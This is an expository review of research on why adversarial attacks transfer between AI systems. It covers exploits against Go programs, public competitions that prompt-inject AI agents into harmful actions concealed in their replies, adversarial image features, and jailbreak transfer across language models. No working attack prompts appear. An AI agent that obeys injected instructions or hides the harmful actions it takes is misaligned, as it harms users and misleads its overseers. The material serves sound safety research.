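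Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training KataGo to beat the attacker and training the attacker to beat KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it reached roughly the level of top human players. In each case they then trained an attacker against the result. The table also includes the 47% that Wang and colleagues had already reached against the KataGo of May 2023:

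| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by the retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, KataGo of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. All five attackers used rings, though the rings differed in size and contents. Another attacker found an exploit without rings. It got the December 2023 KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo searched less.

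The defences did make attacks harder to mount. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker. A new attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 search steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer. This is the relevant result for transfer, because retraining an attacker shows only that a weakness persists.

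### What rule do the Go programs share?

Amateurs deal with the ring easily, so it is not hard for every learner. Each program apparently learned a similar rule on its own. They did not copy the weakness from the same human games, because KataGo learned by playing itself and the vision transformer trained only on games it had generated.

KataGo's developer suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. In the terms used for animals, the network would be using stones that look well connected to their neighbours as a cue that the whole group can avoid capture. In ordinary games the two nearly always go together. Such a rule could fail on a ring because every part of the ring has neighbours on both sides, even though the ring as a whole has nowhere to escape.

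This is still a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed a ring. The clearest differences were in a few channels of one layer, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. So the network processes rings differently, but nobody has worked out the rule it follows.

Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are not the cause, and considered self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that always plays an opponent with its own habits may never reach the positions where those habits fail. However, the vision transformer could still have learned a local rule. It can compare distant parts of the board, but training puts no pressure on it to do so if a local rule wins nearly every training game.

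Besides playing the same game, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer all followed KataGo's basic recipe of self-play combined with a search that looks ahead. A useful experiment would train one program by self-play and another against a varied population of opponents, using the same network for both, then run one fixed attacker on each. If only the self-play program lost to rings, the rule would come from the recipe. If both lost, it would more likely come from how rarely rings matter in Go.

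### Competitions to attack AI agents

An *AI agent* is a language model that can take actions, such as sending emails or changing files. The largest tests of transfer between language models come from public competitions in which people try to make agents misbehave. The security company Gray Swan ran two of these competitions with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second.

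| | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attacks rerun afterwards | 4,700 | 2,679 |
| Models in the rerun | 19 | 15 |

The first competition included both direct requests and instructions hidden in material the agent would read. The second used only hidden instructions, and participants usually also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing what had happened. In each competition, a little over 3% of all attempts succeeded. Participants in the second submitted only their more promising attempts for judging, and about 13% of those succeeded.

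Success rates also depend on how success is defined. In the second competition, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored how well the reply concealed it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these also passed the concealment test, so its official rate is 8.5%.

For the rerun, the organisers of the first competition selected attacks that had succeeded and tried them on other models. With one try per scenario, the attacks got agents to break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten tries, they worked on most models in nearly all scenarios. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so nobody could have developed the attacks on them. Models from the same developer tended to fail on the same attacks. Zou said in *Current State of AI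 Agent Security*, a talk on these results, that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

Success rates varied more widely in the second rerun. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These rates include attacks that had originally worked on the same model, which matters most for Opus 4.5. The set contained 44 such attacks, and at least half worked again. They account for at least 22 of the model's roughly 67 failures, so attacks from other models succeeded at most about 1.7% of the time.

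*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, stresses that attacks carried over from robust models to weaker ones but not the other way. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those from Qwen worked on Opus. Much of this follows from the arithmetic described earlier, because almost any attack works better on Qwen than on Opus. But that can't explain all of it, because Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of all the attacks and on at least 44% of those from Opus. Attacks that work on a resistant model therefore seem to be stronger, or to exploit something more widely shared, though 44 attacks is a small sample and some may be near-copies of each other.

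Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the models with private weights. Because the researchers chose these attacks for having failed elsewhere, the set can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but it does show that many successful attacks are specific to weaker models.

Another difficulty is that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. The rerun partly addresses this by using fixed wording, but an attack's author may have had other models in mind besides its official source. One participant's template, in 63 slightly different versions, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It exploits the habit of obeying text that looks authoritative, which many models clearly share, but the participant may also have adjusted the wording to suit each model.

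Such templates are often called universal, but the word has several meanings. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a universal jailbreak is a general way around a single model's rules. The institute's testers took minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes patterns that recurred across different applications among 1,433 winning attacks in another competition. Neither result measures transfer between models.

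### Attacks on newer models

Gray Swan has continued to run competitions and update its set of attacks. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on a 2026 version containing 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they had worked on many models. Anthropic reports results only for models that had not been targets in the competitions, because attackers tailor their attacks to the models they target, which makes those models score worse. The results therefore measure transfer to new models fairly cleanly, although the selected attacks are more transferable than usual.

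| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed within 15 tries 9.2% of the time, and most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. So exploits still cross between developers, but how often depends heavily on the target. The comparison is not entirely even, because Anthropic's models ran with filters that sometimes passed a task to an older Claude model, and Anthropic does not know what extra protection the other models had. Fable 5.1 did about equally well whether or not the older model took over, so the handoff probably explains little of the gap.

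Repeated tries helped less than they would if each were independent. At 0.6% per try, 15 independent tries on Fable 5 would succeed at least once 8.6% of the time, but the observed rate was 6.5%. This is probably because successes cluster in a few weak scenarios, and further tries elsewhere add little.

CAISI has argued that tests of agents need to adapt because a model that resists old attacks may still be easy to attack in new ways. Anthropic reports, for example, that Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then used it against newer ones without further training. With 200 attempts per scenario, it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 on Fable 5.1 without special protection against prompt injection, and in 18 with it. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.0% above, because the attacker was trained on the same scenarios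 and had far more tries. They also measure whether skill at attacking carries over, not whether a fixed exploit does.

Anthropic reports that fixed attacks on web-browsing agents, first developed on Claude Opus 4.7, still work on more recent Claude models when the extra safeguards are off. But models from one developer can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. An automated attacker succeeded in 9.3% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 and 0.3% on Claude Sonnet 5. Both models reasoned before acting, and neither used the extra safeguards.

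## Do models share weaknesses because they learn the same features from the data?

Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one network, and the images also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data. The two halves shared no images but contained the same regularities, which each network could have learned independently. If this explains the shared weakness, image classifiers resemble the distantly related insects that mistake asphalt for water because they all find water by looking for polarised light. The main alternative is that networks share weaknesses because of how developers build and train them, regardless of the data.

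### Two linear scorers

The idea is easiest to see in two simple programs that decide whether a picture shows a 7. Each program multiplies the picture's pixel values by its own list of weights and adds up the results, and a total above zero counts as a 7. We can treat each list of weights as an arrow of length 1, pointing in the direction that raises the total fastest.

An attacker who may change the picture by a distance of e does best to move it straight along the source's arrow, which changes the source's score by e. The same change moves the target's score by

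e × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two arrows. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose that e is 2 and the target's score is 1 away from the point where its answer changes. With a cosine of 0.6, the attack moves the score by 1.2 and flips the answer. With a cosine of 0.3 it moves the score by only 0.6, and the target still gets the picture right.

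Chance alone produces very little of this overlap. If two linear scorers each have 784 random weights, the cosine between their weight vectors is typically about 1/√784, or 0.036, and the same attack moves the target by about 0.07. So if attacks transfer between linear scorers, something must have pushed their weights in similar directions, and the training data are the obvious candidate.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis et al., 2018) applies the same reasoning to nonlinear networks. For small enough changes to the input, a network behaves roughly like a linear scorer whose arrow is the gradient of its error with respect to the input. A change of size e then raises the target's error by about e × G × cos θ, where G is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes. If e is 2 and G is 3, even a cosine of 0.3 raises the error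 by about 1.8. The formula includes the target's sensitivity but not the source's, which is one reason attacks may transfer more easily from A to B than from B to A.

The linear account of transfer goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a linear classifier and to a network whose units each respond only near one particular point. When the linear classifier also made a mistake, it gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the other network. Both rates are well above the 11% or so expected from random wrong answers. They concluded that linear behaviour was a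 major cause of transfer but did not explain all of it.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the assumption that networks are linear around a picture. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the paper counts the pieces between a picture and its altered version. It found more pieces in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, whereas the linear account predicts that both pictures lie on the same piece. This is good evidence against the assumption, but weaker evidence against the explanation of transfer, because a path can cross many pieces that all slope roughly the same way, and the cosine would still be informative.

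### Training on mislabelled pictures

The linear account explains how an attack transfers if two networks have similar gradients, but not why their gradients are similar. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the reason lies in the data. A *feature* here is any property of a picture that helps to predict its label. A *robust* feature still predicts the label after small changes to the pixels. A *non-robust* feature also genuinely predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but a change too faint for people to notice can make it indicate the wrong one.

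Their main experiment began with a network trained on ordinary photographs. For each training photograph, they picked a wrong class, altered the pixels slightly until the network predicted that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. For example, a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", though any person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on only these relabelled photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

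They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and with a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection. They chose the wrong class at random in one version of the experiment. In the other, they chose it based on the right class, so every dog, for example, got the same wrong label.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
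| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fresh network did far better, although nearly every label in its training data looked wrong to a person. It must have learned patterns from the faint alterations that also hold in ordinary photographs. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the fresh network would have learned nothing from them about real dogs and cats.

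Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the version with random labels. The alterations can also add faint traces of robust features, which explain at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy. The version with fixed labels deals with this problem by always pairing a dog's visible shape with the wrong label, so a network that relied on shape would get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed labels is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3% with random labels, even though it is lower.

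This also strengthens the case for calling adversarial images exploits in the sense used for cuckoos. The non-robust feature is a cue that was reliable during training, and the altered picture presents the cue without the animal. Since the cue is in the data, other networks trained on similar data will probably learn it too, and an attack that uses it should work on them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. This result is only suggestive, because the test included just five architectures.

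### Attacks that don't transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with features of the data. He altered pictures to fool one network while also making sure, at each step, that they did not fool ten others with the same architecture. He then tried the results on a newly trained network that had played no part in this:

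| Limit on the alteration | Method | Fools the source | Fools a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Total change | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |
| Change to each pixel | Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Change to each pixel | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |

A picture counts as fooling the new network only if the network gives the specific wrong answer the attack aimed for. Such answers seldom transferred between networks in Liu and colleagues' experiments with photographs, but the networks in this experiment shared an architecture and had only ten classes to choose from.

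Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his own adversarial examples, and the fresh network scored under 3% on ordinary photographs. It had learned the visible content instead, so it gave the shifted label for more than 70% of the photographs.

He also constructed a task with no brittle features, in which a network had to tell black squares from white ones. The pixels had a little noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A network that had memorised the wrong labels would change its answer after a tiny alteration, although a simple rule could have withstood one 90 times as large. This weakness came from overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training examples along with the general pattern.

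In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. They welcomed the result because the attacks from which a new network learned nothing were also the ones that didn't transfer. The two sides hardly disagree on the narrower question of transfer. It isn't surprising that attacks designed not to fool ten networks also didn't fool an eleventh, but the design didn't guarantee that they would be useless for training.

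In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind is. They altered CIFAR-10 pictures to fool one network, then checked how much the alteration changed the combined answer of four others that differed only in random seed. When no pixel could change by more than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, about 64% of successful attacks barely affected the other four. The share fell to 40% at three steps, 15% at five and 0.2% at eight. As the allowed change grew, attacks went from mostly exploiting quirks of one network to mostly exploiting something all five had learned.

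Their measure is partly circular, since it identifies a feature by whether the attack transfers to other networks, but a separate test supports it. When Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped and recoloured the altered pictures, standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while 86% of those designed not to transfer went back to the right one. The team also reduced the quirks alone, using a training method that favours weights that still work after small disturbances. This cut the 64% to 28% without making the network's features any harder to manipulate.

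### Why separate training runs learn the same cues

A network does not necessarily learn every useful cue in the data. Several rules fitted Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons equally well, and networks that each learned a different rule would have few weaknesses in common. Shortcut learning explains why a network may rely on position instead of shape, but to explain why many networks learn the same shortcut, we also need *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn the simplest features sufficient for the task. Crawford and colleagues mention both ideas as background to the features explanation.

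A small example shows how training can favour one cue. Suppose every picture of a cow gives a grass reading of 3 and a horn reading of 1, and every other picture gives −3 and −1. A linear scorer has to output 1 for cows and −1 for everything else. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the grass weight grows three times as fast as the horn weight. If both start at zero, training stops when they reach 0.3 and 0.1. Grass then contributes 0.9 of a cow's score and horns only 0.1, although horns alone would have been enough. (A strong signal stands in here for a simple one, which is something of a liberty.)

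Now give two scorers slightly different starting weights:

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (grass, horns) | 0.02, −0.06 | −0.02, 0.06 |
| Final weights (grass, horns) | 0.32, 0.04 | 0.28, 0.16 |
| Score for a cow | 1 | 1 |
| Score for a cow without grass (−3, 1) | −0.92 | −0.68 |
| Effect of adding 1 to grass and taking 3 from horns | +0.20 | −0.20 |

Both scorers get every training picture right, and both miss a cow with no grass around it. But the change in the last row raises one score and lowers the other. Grass and horns never vary in this way in the training pictures, so training doesn't remove the difference created by the scorers' starting weights. The scorers therefore share one weakness that comes from the data, and each has another of its own.

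In real networks, the architecture also affects which features are easy to learn. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compares 69 image classifiers by how well attacks transfer between them. Changing the architecture affected transfer more than changing the starting weights or the training settings. Engstrom and colleagues accept that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of the brittle features.

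### Do different architectures use the same features?

A standard comparison can rate two networks as similar even when they rely on different features. Jones's article *a better index of similarity* gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. Most pictures of cats contain both, so the two networks respond to the same pictures.

To avoid this, Jones and his co-authors start with a picture of something else, such as a toucan, and adjust it until the network represents it the way it represents a cat. With the tail network, this produces a toucan with a cat's tail, which the ear network doesn't respond to. On ordinary photographs, the average similarity between nine architectures was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was much lower on the adjusted pictures, so the features the architectures relied on differed more than the usual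 measure suggested.

*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust through *adversarial training*, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) reports much the same result for four architectures on CIFAR-10. A plausible reason is that adversarial training rules out brittle features, leaving fewer for the networks to learn.

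Jones and colleagues also found that a robust network's features overlap with those of many ordinary networks, but that the overlap is asymmetric. This resembles the one-way transfer from resistant AI agents to weaker ones, but the resemblance may be a coincidence, since one result concerns photographs and the other written instructions.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with more measures and more collections of pictures. On ImageNet, robust networks again had more similar representations. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, the trend held for the adjusted pictures but mostly not for ordinary ones. The networks' answers to ordinary pictures agreed less as robustness increased. The researchers traced this to the last layer, which turns the representation into an answer, and found that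 retraining that layer made the answers more similar. So robust networks seem to use more similar features, but that doesn't mean they will make the same mistakes.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied which differences between inputs networks ignore. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network's internal activity matched its activity for a natural picture. The result is a *model metamer*, which the network treats as equivalent to the original. When they matched activity at a late stage of the network, the metamers often still looked like noise. People sorting them into 16 categories did little better than chance, although the network recognised them as easily as the photographs. Metamers of speech gave similar results.

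Other networks also tended to fail to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise. A network that classifies noise as a dog has therefore learned to ignore differences that affect what both people and other networks recognise. This is hard to explain if the data alone determine what a network learns, but it fits the example of the two scorers, where training left some directions unconstrained. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, while training on random noise of the same size did not. Even with adversarial training, metamers from late stages were much harder to recognise than natural pictures.

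### People as the most distant target

If some of the features are really in the data, people may have learned some of them too. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 strange patterns that the network AlexNet had classified as familiar objects. For each pattern, people chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from another pattern. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 patterns.

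The participants might have done this by matching colours, since an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore asked other people to choose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". This second group still favoured the first choice for 71% of the patterns. In another version, people saw all 48 labels, and AlexNet's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% from guessing. Asking people simply what the pattern was, without mentioning a machine, made little difference.

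These results show that people can see some of what the network responds to, but not that the patterns fool them, because they had to choose a label from the list even if the pattern looked like nothing to them. In the experiment with altered digits, people had to say which digit the picture resembled other than the one it obviously was. Their answers matched the network's more often than chance for 73 of 100 pictures, but a person could guess why a machine might call a picture a 7 while still recognizing it as a 4.

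*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* comes closer to a test of transfer, because the alterations were faint and people did not know their purpose. But influencing which of two images someone picks is a much weaker effect than making them misidentify what an image shows. If an attack has some effect on people, a shared cue is a reasonable explanation. But people differ from networks in eyes, brains and experience, so if an attack has no effect on them, we can't tell which difference is responsible.

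### The same data, but different jailbreaks

Nearly all this evidence comes from images. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much training data matter for language models. They used three base models trained separately on each of 25 collections of pretraining text. They then gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

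For each pair of models, they calculated how closely the success rates of the prompts matched. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts worked best on both models, and 0 that there was no relationship:

| What the two models share | Correlation | Prompts that reliably work on one and also on the other | Same best jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
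| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

Training a new base model on the same text lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the text as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Chang and colleagues also pretrained one model twice more with the same starting weights and the same text in the same order. These reruns differed only in hardware, software and tiny details of how the chips did the calculations, yet the models built on them correlated at only 0.844 with each other and with those built on the original.

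This is a serious problem for the simplest data explanation, that models trained on the same text should have the same weaknesses. Jailbreaks still often transfer between models with different bases and different data. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 92% as well on such models, partly because some prompts work against almost any model. On a subset of prompts that combined 91 templates with 300 harmful requests, Chang and colleagues removed the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request. The advantage of sharing a base model then rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the agreement between separately trained models therefore came from the general strength of the prompts, and the rest depended heavily on the particular training run.

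The data accounted for about half the variation in how often the models failed, although the estimate is very uncertain (12% to 70%). So the choice of text may make a model easier or harder to jailbreak in general without determining which jailbreaks work.

The 25 collections may also have been too similar for a fair test. They differed in source, filtering and deduplication, but large collections of text probably share many regularities. Two models could then learn the same cues from different collections, as networks did from separate halves of the digits.

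In the main comparison, every model also had the same safety data. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other safety data and found almost the same advantage for a shared base model (0.178, compared with 0.175). That makes the result more general, but it doesn't show how similar two models would be if they had learned to refuse from different examples. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one base model on different safety data and check whether the same jailbreaks still work on them.

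The largest of these models had one billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), far fewer than a leading chatbot has. Larger models might agree more if they learn the regularities in text more completely, or less if they have more ways to fit the same data. Testing this would require several pretraining runs on the same text, and a single run at seven billion parameters has taken about 15,000 hours of computing on one type of specialised chip.

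## Do similar representations or a common ancestor explain the transfer?

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, two small language models failed on nearly the same jailbreaks if they shared a base model, and on noticeably different ones if they shared only their training data. This suggests that ancestry matters most. But models with the same base also tend to have similar representations, and that similarity could be why a jailbreak works on both. If similarity is the main cause, chatbots that separate companies built on different base models could share many specific weaknesses, provided they represent text in similar ways, whereas they should share few if the main cause is ancestry.

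### Comparing models by their neighbours

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested the similarity explanation on 20 open models from three families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The models ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Models of different sizes can use lists of numbers of different lengths to represent the same prompt, which makes their representations hard to compare directly. The researchers instead compared which prompts had similar representations within each model.

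Here is the calculation for four prompts, counting only the nearest neighbour of each:

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | How do I bake a cake? | How do I bake a cake? |
| How do I bake a cake? | How do I bake bread? | How do I bake bread? |
| What tax does a cake shop pay? | How do I file a tax return? | How do I bake a cake? |
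| How do I file a tax return? | What tax does a cake shop pay? | What tax does a cake shop pay? |

Each model has four links from a prompt to its neighbour. The two models share three links and have five distinct links between them, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Angell and his co-authors used 10,000 harmless prompts and the 100 nearest neighbours of each. With those settings, two unrelated models would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance and score about 0.005.

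To measure transfer, the researchers applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts from every model. Another language model scored the responses from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help they gave. A jailbreak's *strength* was its average score on the source model, and it succeeded on the target model if at least one response scored 0.5 or more.

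They then calculated how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. The transfer score is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A score of 0.5 means that strength on the source doesn't predict success at all, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly. Unlike a simple transfer rate, this score doesn't rise just because prompts often succeed on the target.

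Highly similar models never had low transfer scores. Dissimilar models sometimes had low scores and sometimes high ones, so a jailbreak can evidently transfer without much similarity of this kind. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and said similarity might be a proxy for something else.

Common ancestry could explain the transfer. Pairs from the same family tended to be more similar, which Angell attributed partly to shared training data and to developers distilling one model from another. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, and three were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The paper's count of 380 pairs includes each pair twice, once in each direction, although it averages the two directions. That leaves 190 different pairs, many of which involve close relatives.

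An audience member objected that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but would refuse harmful requests only afterwards. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample. All 20 models in the study had some safety training, so the finding may hold only among models that have already learned to refuse.

### Making one model more like another

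To test whether similarity causes transfer, the team deliberately made models more similar. They took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair, the student, on answers to harmless prompts from the other, the teacher. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so they added some refusals that the student itself had written to the training data. The student never saw the teacher's response to a harmful request.

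Similarity rose in all three pairs. When Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models' lists of 100 neighbours shared about 59 prompts instead of about 44. After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong against the student worked better on the teacher, both in the standard set and among new attacks developed on the distilled student. For the new attacks, the gain was slight in the smallest pair, but Angell put it at nearly half in another pair and higher in the largest.

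This is good causal evidence that training a student on a model's harmless outputs makes attacks on the student transfer to that model more often. It is weaker evidence that the similarity is responsible, because the training may have changed other things about the student, such as which attacks are strong against it. A useful control would distil the same student from a third model. If the student's jailbreaks then transferred just as well to the original target, without any increase in similarity to that target, the result would weaken the similarity explanation.

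Distillation may also pass on resistance. After training on Llama's answers, a Qwen model began to refuse a well-known persona jailbreak that had previously worked very well on it, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. Angell called this an interesting example but warned against drawing strong conclusions from one attack. He also could not say whether the resistance came from Llama or would have followed from any similar training. The same control would help settle this.

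The paper's final version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks asking the model to adopt a persona transfer far more often than ciphers, which disguise the request by changing how it is written. It interprets this as a sign that natural-language jailbreaks exploit what models have in common, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. Persona jailbreaks would then resemble the female cuckoo's hawk-like call, which alarms many birds, and ciphers would resemble an orchid's scent, which attracts the males of one insect species.

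But a simpler possibility is that some ciphers fail to transfer because the target model can't read them, and it might have complied if it could. Angell noted in his talk that a model may fail to understand a scrambled request and give a useless answer. Researchers could check by asking harmless questions in the same cipher and excluding models that can't answer them.

### Two networks that give the same answers

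Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether transfer requires similar representations depends on where the attacker makes the change. An attacker can alter the input, such as the text of a prompt. With access to the model's workings, they can also alter the representation directly, by adding to the numbers the model computes internally.

Suppose two tiny networks each represent an input with two numbers. For one input, network A stores (3, 1) and outputs the first number, 3. Network B stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees, as (1, −3), and outputs minus the second number, which is also 3. If B always stores A's numbers this way, the two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input that fools A fools B equally.

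If the attacker adds 2 to the first internal number, A's output rises from 3 to 5. The same change makes B's internal numbers (3, −3), but B's output stays at 3. The attack fails on B even though both networks give the same output for any given input.

In general, let the representation have H numbers and let A's output be w · φ, where φ is the representation and w is a list of weights. The most damaging internal change of length e points along w, and it moves A's output by e|w|. Let B's representation be A's after a rotation, with B's weights rotated to match so that its outputs stay the same. Adding the unrotated change to B moves its output by

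e|w| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists of weights. The share of the effect that carries over is therefore cos θ. This is the same quantity that determined transfer between the two linear scorers, except that here the arrows are inside the networks and the training data need not line them up.

If the rotation is random, cos θ is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes B the wrong way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

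√(2 / (πH))

With H = 4,096, which is typical for a medium-sized language model, this is about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues also give an upper limit that puts the chance of even a tenth of the effect carrying over at less than three in a billion for the same H.

They point out that real networks differ by more than a random rotation, so the proof shows only that identical behaviour doesn't guarantee that internal attacks transfer. Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in real networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in random seed. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on new classifiers as on those used to develop them, but changes to the internal numbers mostly failed to transfer. Changes to the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks had not diverged much by that point.

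The same happened with language models. The team optimised sequences of internal numbers that acted like a jailbreak when placed before a request, but these mostly had no effect on other models with representations of the same length. The method was unreliable even on the source model, so the language experiments are weaker evidence than those on images.

### Why the altered images failed to transfer

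The theory may explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer of image jailbreaks between language models that accept pictures. In most of their models, an image network turned the picture into numbers, a small *projector* converted these into a form the language model could use, and the language model wrote the reply. Developers train a projector for each combined model, so two models can share an image network and a language model but connect them differently.

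Gupta and colleagues compared the projectors' outputs for 100 pictures and found that no two models had similar ones. By the last layer, models that shared a language model had similar representations again. When the researchers bypassed the projector by optimising an attack just after it, on the language model alone, the attack transferred to other models. This is the best evidence that the projector caused the earlier failures.

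Text jailbreaks did transfer between models of this type. The team developed them on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from zero to 100% and tended to be higher on models that shared a language model with those used for development. Sharing an image network made little difference, as expected, since these tests involved no pictures.

A later version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, attributes the difference to how each kind of input enters the model. It describes text as going through a shared *tokenizer*, which cuts it into standard pieces, and pictures as going through projectors that differ between models. "Shared" is slightly overstated, since developers often use different tokenizers, but every model at least receives the same characters.

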